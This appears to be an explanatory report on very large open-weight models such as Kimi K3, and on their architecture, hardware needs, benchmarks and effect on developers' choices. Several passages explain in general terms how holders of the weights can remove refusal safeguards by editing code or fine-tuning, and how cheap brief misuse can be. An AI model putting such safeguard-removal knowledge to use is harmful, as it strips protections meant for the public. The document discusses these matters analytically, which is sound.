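# Do very large open-weight AI models change what AI developers choose to do?

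## What open weights are and which decisions they could change

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. Many of the best-known AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service that the developer or a partner operates. Since mid-2026, some open-weight models have had one to three trillion weights, and their scores match those the best closed models reached only a few months earlier. A developer whose rival gives away something nearly as good may have to reconsider its prices, releases, safeguards and investments. Whether developers do so is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

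### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. "Parameters" is a slightly broader term for all the numbers that training sets, but in practice people use the two words interchangeably. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose each token, the computer runs a long series of calculations on the text so far, using the parameters.

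Training is the search for good values for a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on experts from more than 30 countries, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller, selected sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

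Inference is running a trained model on new requests, with its weights fixed. A developer pays for training once and for inference on every request, so a firm that downloads another company's weights pays only for inference.

A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, an example from Bengio and colleagues, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A download contains only the model. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a free 1.56-terabyte file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). The file contains K3's 2.8 trillion parameters but not the filters and account checks that a company puts around a model on its own servers.

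### Open weights and open source

Developers and journalists often call these releases "open source", a term with an older and stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI. Under that definition, an open source AI system comes with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people the access they need to exercise those freedoms. It adds that even an approved licence is not enough, because a licence covers only what users may do with the parts they have received.

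Hardly any prominent release meets the full standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires, which is an account of what went into training. The analysis dates from August 2026, before the latest large releases. Complete openness is possible, though. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

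Many cases fall between those two. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, treats openness as a matter of degree. It places the research lab AllenAI's OLMo models far ahead of Meta's Llama, which has little open except its weights, "the most inscrutable component". Moonshot also released somewhat more than K3's weights. ifeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) reports that the company published a technical report and three pieces of the software it had used in training. The article does not list the training data among the released materials, and it says users must follow K3's own licence.

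For competition between developers, the weights matter most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the related point about regulation that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, but the weights are enough to repurpose it. A company that wants to offer a customer-service assistant next month has little need to know how the training data was put together, though that knowledge would be very useful to a company trying to train a better successor. Open weights should therefore increase competition in selling finished models sooner than they spread the skill of making them.

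### What publication makes possible and what it rules out

Publishing a model's weights allows self-hosting, in which users run the model on machines they choose. They then do not have to send confidential data to the developer. Cloud companies can also host the model and sell access to it if the licence allows, so the developer may compete with other sellers of its own model.

Users can also fine-tune the weights, which means training them further on their own examples. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes two cases. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories from domestic open models and its own production data. In Singapore, a national programme adapted the Qwen model of the Chinese company Alibaba to the languages of Southeast Asia. The newspaper is the organ of China's ruling party and has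 reason to praise Chinese models, but neither case depends on its judgement of their quality. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the developer sets the limits and the customer never receives the resulting weights.

A third gain is that outsiders can inspect the model. Researchers with the weights can study its internal workings, test it without the developer's permission, and repeat one another's experiments on a version that does not change. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find a harmful flaw.

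In exchange, the developer gives up the ability to recall the model. Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but the copies people have already made remain. The developer also can't fix the model for everyone at once, as the operator of a closed model can. It can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards, either by stripping out the code that blocks harmful requests or by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Licences can forbid misuse, but they are difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it.

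Developers of open-weight models have to rely mostly on safeguards they apply before publication. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that later users have less to recover. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful ability.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Amazon Ergo

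These releases mark the period:

- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes two gpt-oss models, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019.
- July 2026: Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to that date by the count in Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026).
- November 2026: Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training.
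- December 2026: Amazon publishes Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

Moonshot put both K3 and K3.1 Pro on sale before releasing their weights. In a launch post under its Kimi brand, it put K3 on sale on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. They appeared late that day. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October with its weights promised for 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. Each model was therefore closed for about a week and a half, with the date of its opening already announced, and during that time Moonshot was its only source or chose who else could offer it.

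### Five decisions

A near-equal model that anyone can download could affect a developer's choices in at least five places.

1. What to charge. Customers who can run a similar model themselves, or buy it from a competing host, have less reason to pay a high margin. It does not follow that an open model must be the cheap option. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave Moonshot's launch price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. That equals the price of OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and is half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

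2. Whether and when to publish weights. A developer can publish on the first day, after a delay or never, and it can open an old or small model while it keeps the best one closed. The choice is lopsided, since a closed model can become open at any time and an open one can never become closed again. That gives a cautious developer a reason to wait. A rival's release gives it a reason to stop waiting, because the secret is worth less once something similar is free.

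3. How strictly to guard access. For a closed developer this means deciding whom to admit, which requests to refuse and how closely to watch for abuse. If a comparable open model will answer anyway, strict rules may cost sales and prevent little harm. Bengio and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk: how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. They also warn that many small additions, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Moonshot reasoned in a similar way about K3.1 Pro. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported, the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks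 and a version without the cuts 90.5%. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The published model thus landed just below an open rival, and far above K3, which had managed 33.3%.

4. Whether to train a model or build on someone else's. BOE and the Singaporean programme took the second course and avoided most of the cost of pre-training. Amazon, which could have gone on offering other companies' models, trained Ergo. There is also a middle way, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs only outputs, and closed models produce those too, so a distilled model is not by itself evidence that open weights changed anything.

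5. How much to spend on staying ahead. The frontier is the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date, and holding it is expensive: by early 2026 developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Close followers with open weights could push this spending either way. They shorten the time in which a lead earns money, which makes the lead a worse purchase. But they also take away the income of a company that stands still, and then the only thing left to sell is the next model.

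### When a decision counts as changed

Developers change prices and release models all the time, so a change that follows a large open release is weak evidence that the release caused it. A decision counts as changed by open weights if its timing, its stated reasons and the lack of a better explanation all support that conclusion.

Timing evidence should include the length of the delay as well as the order of events, because the plausible delay varies by decision. A company can cut a price overnight, but a training run takes weeks or months and a data centre takes longer. A company may also act before a release that it expects. Companies' stated reasons need some discounting because most come from launch posts and interviews meant to sell. A reason deserves more weight if it embarrasses the company or if the company gives it under a legal duty to be accurate. Ruling out better explanations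 is usually the hardest part, because cheaper chips, a closed competitor or a new law can each produce the same price cut or tightening of access. The record should also include decisions that did not change. If a closed developer holds its price for months while a near-equal open model is available, that is evidence against an effect.

These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same model, as they do for Ergo. It appeared about four weeks after the weights of K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's launch post (2026) repeatedly compares the two models. Four weeks is very little time to train and test a model of that size, so K3.1 Pro could at most have influenced the decision to publish Ergo. Amazon says it published the model because customers want control over their AI, on their own hardware and with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that customers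 had specifically asked for an open-weight model from a US provider. That request makes most sense if the strong open models came from elsewhere, and it is the best sign that earlier Chinese releases played a part. Another possible explanation is that a company that rents out chips, as Amazon does, can profit from a free model that runs best on them, whatever its rivals publish. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

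## How the largest open-weight models are built and what they need to run

The number of machines needed to hold a model of this size depends on design choices the developer made long before release. Kimi K3 is the best model to examine because its technical report is 47 pages long. *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, reports that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, called the active parameters, to process any one token. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is about a million tokens.

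According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot says it built such a large model because open developers had improved their post-training quickly while their models stayed near one trillion parameters. The company argues that if this continued, open models would come to resemble one another and the closed leaders would pull further ahead.

K3 has 93 layers. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and every layer revises that list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. K3 differs from the usual design in both steps and in how layers pass on their results.

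### Routing each token to a few experts

In a dense model, the feed-forward step runs the same large network on every token. K3 uses a mixture of experts instead. In 92 of its 93 layers, a component called the router picks 16 of 896 smaller networks, the experts, for each token. Two further experts run on every token and tend to do the processing that all text needs. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns these networks a subject. They all start training together, and any specialisation comes from the tokens they receive.

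*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out the routing rule. The router multiplies a token's list x by a small matrix, which gives one score per expert. It adds a correction, b, to each score and selects the experts with the highest totals. The layer then combines their outputs:

y = Σ sₑ · FFNₑ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here FFNₑ is expert e's network and sₑ is that expert's score without the correction, mapped to between 0 and 1. The correction therefore changes which experts run but not the weight each expert's output gets. K3 follows this pattern and also rescales the 16 weights.

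Developers add the correction because routers without it tend to keep choosing the same few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that starts slightly ahead gets more tokens, improves faster and is then sent even more. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rarely chosen experts may then go untrained for a long time. Imbalance also wastes money, because developers spread the experts over many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, and every chip has to wait for the busiest one.

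DeepSeek's earlier remedy was to lower an overloaded expert's correction by a small fixed amount after each step and to raise an underloaded one's by the same amount. With nearly a thousand experts, a fixed amount is either too big, so that the corrections swing back and forth, or too small to catch up. K3 uses quantile balancing, which Jianlin Su proposed in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*. It calculates the right amount directly. Since each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, a balanced expert should receive one token in 56. For a batch of 56,000 tokens that makes 1,000 per expert, and the calculation runs as follows:

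1. For each token, find the 17th-highest corrected score. An expert has to beat this cutoff to be among the 16.
2. For each expert, subtract every token's cutoff from the expert's uncorrected score on that token. The differences are its margins.
3. Sort each expert's margins, take the 1,001st highest, and make its negative the expert's new correction. Exactly 1,000 of the corrected margins are now above zero.
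4. Apply the new corrections to the next batch.

The result is approximate, because changing all the corrections at once also moves the cutoffs, and because the next batch contains different text. No single machine has all the margins, so Moonshot has each machine sort its own into bins and then adds up the counts across machines, which gets within a bin's width of the true value. It would be simpler to average the machines' separate answers, but *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* points out that this average is not the figure for the whole batch. After training, the corrections stay fixed.

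Loads can still be uneven within a single step, so Moonshot wrote software that copies an overloaded expert onto a less busy chip for that step. Every chip then processes the same number of tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of the report and the published code, says Moonshot proves that there is always a way to balance the tokens equally if each chip keeps a limited number of spare slots.

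### Experts in a narrower space

Sending tokens between chips takes time, and K3 sends each token to twice as many experts as its predecessor, Kimi K2, did. To offset this, Moonshot halved the amount of data sent to each expert. The layer compresses a token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending them to the routed experts, then expands the combined result. K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts and K3 sends 3,584 to each of 16, so the total is 57,344 in both cases. SemiAnalysis thinks this is probably why Moonshot chose those figures.

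Compression adds two matrix multiplications to a chain that already had several, and the longer the chain, the more numbers can grow, sometimes until training fails. To limit this growth, K3 rescales the experts' combined output before expanding it. It also uses an activation function, the non-linear step inside each expert, that behaves normally for small values but whose output cannot exceed 100.

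### Kimi Delta Attention

Attention needs much more computation and memory for long texts. Each attention layer in K3 has 96 heads that work in parallel. In the standard form, a head turns every token into three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token, uses the softmax function to convert the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. All the earlier keys and values have to stay in memory, in the KV cache. The cache and the work per token both grow with each token, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much attention work in total.

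Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) belongs to a family called linear attention, which drops the softmax. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over the earlier tokens. The model can get the same output by first adding up the products kᵢvᵢᵀ, each a table of 128 by 128 numbers, and then applying q to the total, S. Because S does not depend on the query, the model can update it as each token arrives and then discard that token's key and value. S stays at 16,384 entries whether the model has processed ten tokens or a million.

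A table that only accumulates soon becomes a blur, so KDA edits it at each token:

- Forget: multiply each of the 128 rows of S by its own factor between 0 and 1. The model computes these factors from the current token, so some rows can fade within a few tokens while others last through a whole document.
- Correct: look up what S currently returns for the new key, r = Sᵀk, and change S to S + βk(v − r)ᵀ. The number β sets how completely the new value replaces the old one.
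- Read: the output is Sᵀq.

Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and much later to 7. In a simplified picture, both lines produce nearly the same key. If the model then looks up the variable, plain linear attention would return a mixture of the two values, whereas KDA removes the 3 when it writes the 7.

A fixed table cannot always return a chosen token exactly. A head's keys have 128 components, so after 128 tokens some keys must overlap. K3 therefore keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, with one after every three KDA layers and one more at the end. These 24 layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token instead of separate keys and values for all 96 heads, a compression of about 42-fold.

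With 16-bit numbers and one text of the full 1,048,576 tokens, ordinary attention in all 93 layers would need a cache of about 4.8 terabytes, three times the size of the model itself. MLA in all 93 layers would need about 112 gigabytes. K3's mixture of KDA and MLA needs about 29 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the 24 MLA layers. MLA therefore reduces the memory needed by a factor of more than 40, and using KDA in the other layers reduces it by a further factor of slightly under four. For texts under roughly 2,900 tokens, the mixture takes more memory than MLA alone would, because KDA's tables have their full size from the first token.

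Serving the model reduces this advantage somewhat. When a coding assistant sends back a long conversation with a few new lines, a good host reuses its earlier work. With MLA's cache, it can do so from almost any point in the text, but a KDA table holds only its latest state, so hosts have to save copies along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, saves one every 32,000 tokens. At that rate a full window needs 32 copies, which would add about 7 gigabytes. Having no copies is worse. In an example from Moonshot's report, a request has 400,000 old tokens and 4,000 new ones, and a host that has lost the saved work must process about a hundred times as much text as one that kept it.

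Moonshot first tried KDA in a model of 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear* reported that a mixture of KDA and full attention outperformed full attention alone under fair comparisons, but its artificial memory tasks went up to only 2,048 tokens. According to public research notes on K3, Moonshot lengthened K3's training texts in four stages, from 8,000 to a million tokens. The model was therefore trained on texts of the advertised length, but how well it uses them has to be tested.

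### Attention Residuals

In a standard network, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. By layer 93, layer 2's output is one small term in a long sum, and later layers cannot retrieve it separately. Attention Residuals let each layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others, using the same procedure as attention between tokens. Each layer compares a learned query with the earlier layers' outputs to get a set of weights, then takes the weighted average of those outputs as its input.

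Letting all 93 layers read from all the others would require moving a lot of data between chips, so K3 groups them into seven blocks of twelve and one of nine. Each layer reads the totals of finished blocks, the partial total of its own block and the original token. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, says this requires about 4% more computation in training and 2% more at inference, for a small but consistent improvement in results. SemiAnalysis cites a gain equivalent to training with 1.25 times the compute.

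### What the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency measures

Moonshot says that its combined changes improved "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. This figure is based on validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text held back from training. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, so they can train models with different amounts of it and fit a curve to the results. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot fitted one curve for the K2 design and one for K3. The K3 curve reaches the same loss as K2 with about 40% of the training computation.

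*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. With K3's methods, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ should have been enough. In pre-training, a company that can't buy all the chips it wants gains as much from this saving as it would from having two and a half times as many chips.

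Moonshot made this measurement itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat it without the training data and a large budget. The measured gain of 2.5 times combines the effects of the new architecture, better data and better training settings. If the gains multiply, Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25 and everything else for a factor of two, but the published summary figure doesn't show how much of the second factor came from the data. This matters to rivals because they can copy the architecture from the report but not the data. Despite these gains, each token takes over three times as much arithmetic in K3 as in K2, because K3 has more than three times as many active parameters.

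### How the other large models compare

Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Alibaba's largest open release, describes a design very similar to K3's. The model uses 10 of 512 routed experts and one shared expert, and three of every four layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet is the immediate predecessor of KDA and differs mainly in that a head's whole table fades at one rate. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, *DeepSeek V4* instead describes two kinds of attention layer that both shorten the cache by merging neighbouring tokens. One attends to only a selection of the merged entries, while the other merges more aggressively and attends to all of them. The table's figures for K2 come from a newsletter summary of the K3 report; the summary is slightly more precise than K2's own abstract.

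| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Context window (tokens) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 128,000 | MLA |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% | 1,048,576 | 69 KDA layers, 24 MLA |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | 262,144; extendable to 1,010,000 | 69 Gated DeltaNet layers, 23 full |
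| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | about 1 million | compressed sparse and heavily compressed |

Amazon's Ergo is about the size of K2. All the models in the table use 3 to 4% of their parameters per token, so the larger ones do more computation per token as well as storing more. The context figures are less alike than they look, because K3 was trained at a million tokens, while Qwen3.8's native limit is about a quarter of that and the user has to switch on the extension. The Qwen download is also text-only. Alibaba reserves image input and a default million-token window for Qwen3.8-Max, the version it sells.

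These developers borrow from one another. K3's MLA layers and shared experts originated at DeepSeek. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced all 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small learned component picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the models that use KDA. Publishing a technical report thus spreads some of the skill of making such models, and does so faster than releasing the weights alone. However, Moonshot has withheld a few pieces. Its fast public code for KDA covers reading a prompt, but not the backward calculations of training or generating an answer token by token.

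Training hardware is the hardest item to compare, because neither K3's model card nor Qwen's lists the chips used. According to K3's card, Moonshot ran several of its benchmark tests on H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but this shows only which chips it had for testing. Meituan, a Chinese company, reportedly trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips. If so, training a model of this class no longer requires access to Nvidia chips.

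### Memory and arithmetic

To run a model at a useful speed, a machine must hold all its parameters in its chips' fast memory, even those that are idle for a given token, because the next token may use them. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits (half a byte) each, and Moonshot used post-training to make the model tolerate this low precision. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were stored this way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes.

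The dimensions in the model card account for the difference. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts have 2.72 trillion parameters in total. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scale for every group of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, so the experts take up about 1.45 terabytes. SemiAnalysis's configuration page for K3 lists the parts that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit format, including the attention layers and the shared experts. These parts have about 57 billion parameters and take up another 0.11 terabytes at 16 bits each, bringing the total to 1.56 terabytes.

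The usual estimate is two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. K3 therefore needs about 208 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. The 16 experts chosen in each layer contain a total of about 49 billion active parameters across all layers, and the parts that run for every token contain the rest. So the routed experts account for less than half of the operations, although they hold 98% of the model's parameters.

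NVIDIA writes that Qwen3.8's serving costs scale with its active parameters, not its total. That is a fair description of the arithmetic for short texts, but it omits memory, which scales with the total, and the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones. In K3's 24 full-attention layers, comparing a new token with one earlier token takes at least 1.2 million operations over all the heads. At about 176,000 tokens of context, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else combined, and at a million tokens they take six times as much. Coding agents already work near 176,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis recorded real sessions with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn. This would explain why Moonshot changed exactly those 24 layers in K3.1 Pro. SemiAnalysis had predicted in August that the company would move away from MLA for this kind of work.

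### Which machines can hold K3

The best graphics cards for home computers have only a few tens of gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs several data-centre chips. Spheron, a cloud company, compares two standard eight-chip servers. One with Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, about 743 more than K3 needs. One with the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536, about 25 too few, so K3 would need two of those servers. vLLM's guide to running K3, Nvidia's deployment guide and Hyperstack, another cloud company, cover other chips.

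| Chip | Number for one copy of K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | SemiAnalysis, Spheron |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8 at least | vLLM |
| AMD MI355X or MI350X | 8 at least | vLLM |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | Hyperstack |
| Nvidia GB200 | 16 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia H200 | 32 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | Hyperstack |

The H100 is not on vLLM's list of supported chips, and Hyperstack presents its setup as a workaround. Spreading the model over several servers also requires a very fast network between them, as Lambda specifies for its 16-GPU recipe.

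Compressing the model further doesn't always reduce the number of GPUs it needs. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* compares several versions of Alibaba's model. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the requirement from 48 H200s to 16. Another version, which also has some of the experts removed, is a fifth smaller than the 4-bit one but still needs 16 H200s, or 8 B300s, because the software can split the model only into certain numbers of equal parts.

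These are minimums for loading the model. Kimi's launch post for K3 recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, and SemiAnalysis's serving tests show why. One server with eight B300s had room for 3.25 million tokens of cache, enough for about three texts of the maximum length. When SemiAnalysis replayed its recorded coding sessions, total output rose until about eight were running at once. With more sessions, the server kept discarding saved work that it needed again moments later, and the share of input it could reuse fell below 10%, when 95% should have been possible.

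A very large model can answer a single user quickly, but serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware. In vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), 16 GB300s produced 118 tokens a second for each user, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. When vLLM ran Qwen3.8 on eight GB300s, each chip processed 108 tokens a second, counting input and output, with one request at a time, and 2,170 with 128 requests at once. Each user's answer slowed from 101 tokens a second to 18. Batching helps because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many requests. A mixture of experts needs especially large batches to benefit. K3 uses 1 in 56 of its experts for each token, so a batch of 56 tokens brings each expert only one token on average.

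### Who can run such a model

Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Many companies, universities and government agencies could pay that, and an organisation with confidential data may find it worth the money. They can also buy the machines, and Dell lists one of its B300 servers as compatible with K3. But few of these organisations have enough simultaneous requests to keep the chips busy. An organisation that sends one request at a time pays about twenty times as much per token as one that handles 128 at once, according to vLLM's figures for Qwen3.8.

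Most users will therefore get these models from a host that serves many customers at once. On 30 July, three days after K3's weights appeared, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, listed six companies besides Moonshot selling access to it. If K3 puts pressure on the prices of closed models, it does so mainly through companies like these rather than through customers who run the model themselves.

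The hardware is a weaker barrier against misuse than against everyday self-hosting, because someone with a harmful purpose may need the model only briefly and doesn't have to care about cost per token. A day on Hyperstack's machines costs about $1,500. Retraining all the weights to remove safeguards would take considerably more memory than running the model. Other methods need less memory than full retraining because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. NVIDIA already offers software for training Qwen3.8 this way.

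## Developers' benchmark claims and what repeat tests find

The first test results for a new model usually come from the company that wants to sell it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it compared the model with two leading closed ones in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reproduced these rows:

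| Test | K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding jobs) | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| BenchCAD (rebuilding 3D objects, with tools allowed) | 92.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex multi-step tasks) | 43.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (questions on financial documents) | 64.4 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
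| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |

Most of these tests measure agents, models that carry out a task step by step with software tools. Moonshot ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from elsewhere. As Franzen points out, the conditions differed, so the scores in the table do not come from a single controlled trial.

Outsiders can check the first row because the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public. They cover areas such as software engineering, system administration and data processing, and a model passes a task only if its work passes every automatic check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model three attempts at every task. Franzen reports that it measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, which is 1.3 points above Moonshot's figure, a difference of less than one task. Chance alone gives a score from three attempts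 per task a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so the two results agree. The 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is also too small to distinguish from chance. Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service because the weights were not yet available.

Terminal-Bench Science, in the last row, also has the model work at a command line, but on tasks from real scientific research, and K3.1 Pro is 25 to 30 points behind. This result is easy to believe because it is unflattering to Moonshot. Outside tests also showed uneven gains from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on the physics test CritPt. Moonshot attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, and such training would be expected to help most with the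 kinds of work it rewards. On this evidence, Moonshot is a near-equal rival to a closed developer that mostly sells coding help, but not to one that sells to research laboratories.

### What Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3

In its July launch post for K3, Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it consistently beat the other models tested. Outside results were similar. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's (2026) combined score, K3 got 57 at launch, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol. The best open-weight model before it, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51.

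Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability. Terminal-Bench results partly support that warning. K3 scored 88.3 and Sol 88.8 on version 2.1, according to Mozilla, but K3 scored only 13% on version 4.0, as mentioned above. The nearest figures for closed models of the same generation are from version 3.0, whose 74 tasks include all 66 of version 4.0. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench lists Sol at 34.4%, Fable 5 at 33.8% and GLM-5.2 at 5.1%.

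The comparison is rough because Terminal-Bench's developers repaired 19 tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours for version 4.0, and they ask testers to rerun every model after such changes. Sol also had the advantage of running in its own developer's software. Even so, two models that were half a point apart on version 2.1 appear to be about 20 points apart on version 4.0. Both had passed nearly every task on version 2.1, so their near-tie there was poor evidence that they are equal.

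### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests, which Artificial Analysis runs itself with the same prompts and settings for every model. The company replaces a test when the best models have nearly solved it or when a more realistic one becomes available. The table compares the weights in versions 4.1 and 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June and used it for K3's launch score.

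| Test | Version 4.1 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks from 44 occupations) | 20% | none |
| τ³-Bench Banking (banking scenarios) | 14% | none |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | none |
| GPQA (science questions) | 6% | none |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | none |
| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0) | 16% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (full, then a refined subset) | 12% | 10% |
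| AA-Omniscience (facts, and not guessing) | 12% | 15% |
| CritPt (full, then a harder subset) | 6% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (tasks within long business projects) | none | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | none | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | none | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | none | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | none | 5% |

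More than half the weight in the newer version comes from tests that were not in the older one. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same version. K3 scored 57 in July but 44 by October on version 4.3.2, although nobody had changed the model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the newer model 55 on the same version, 11 points higher than K3. Comparing the two launch scores, 57 and 55, would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's newer model was worse.

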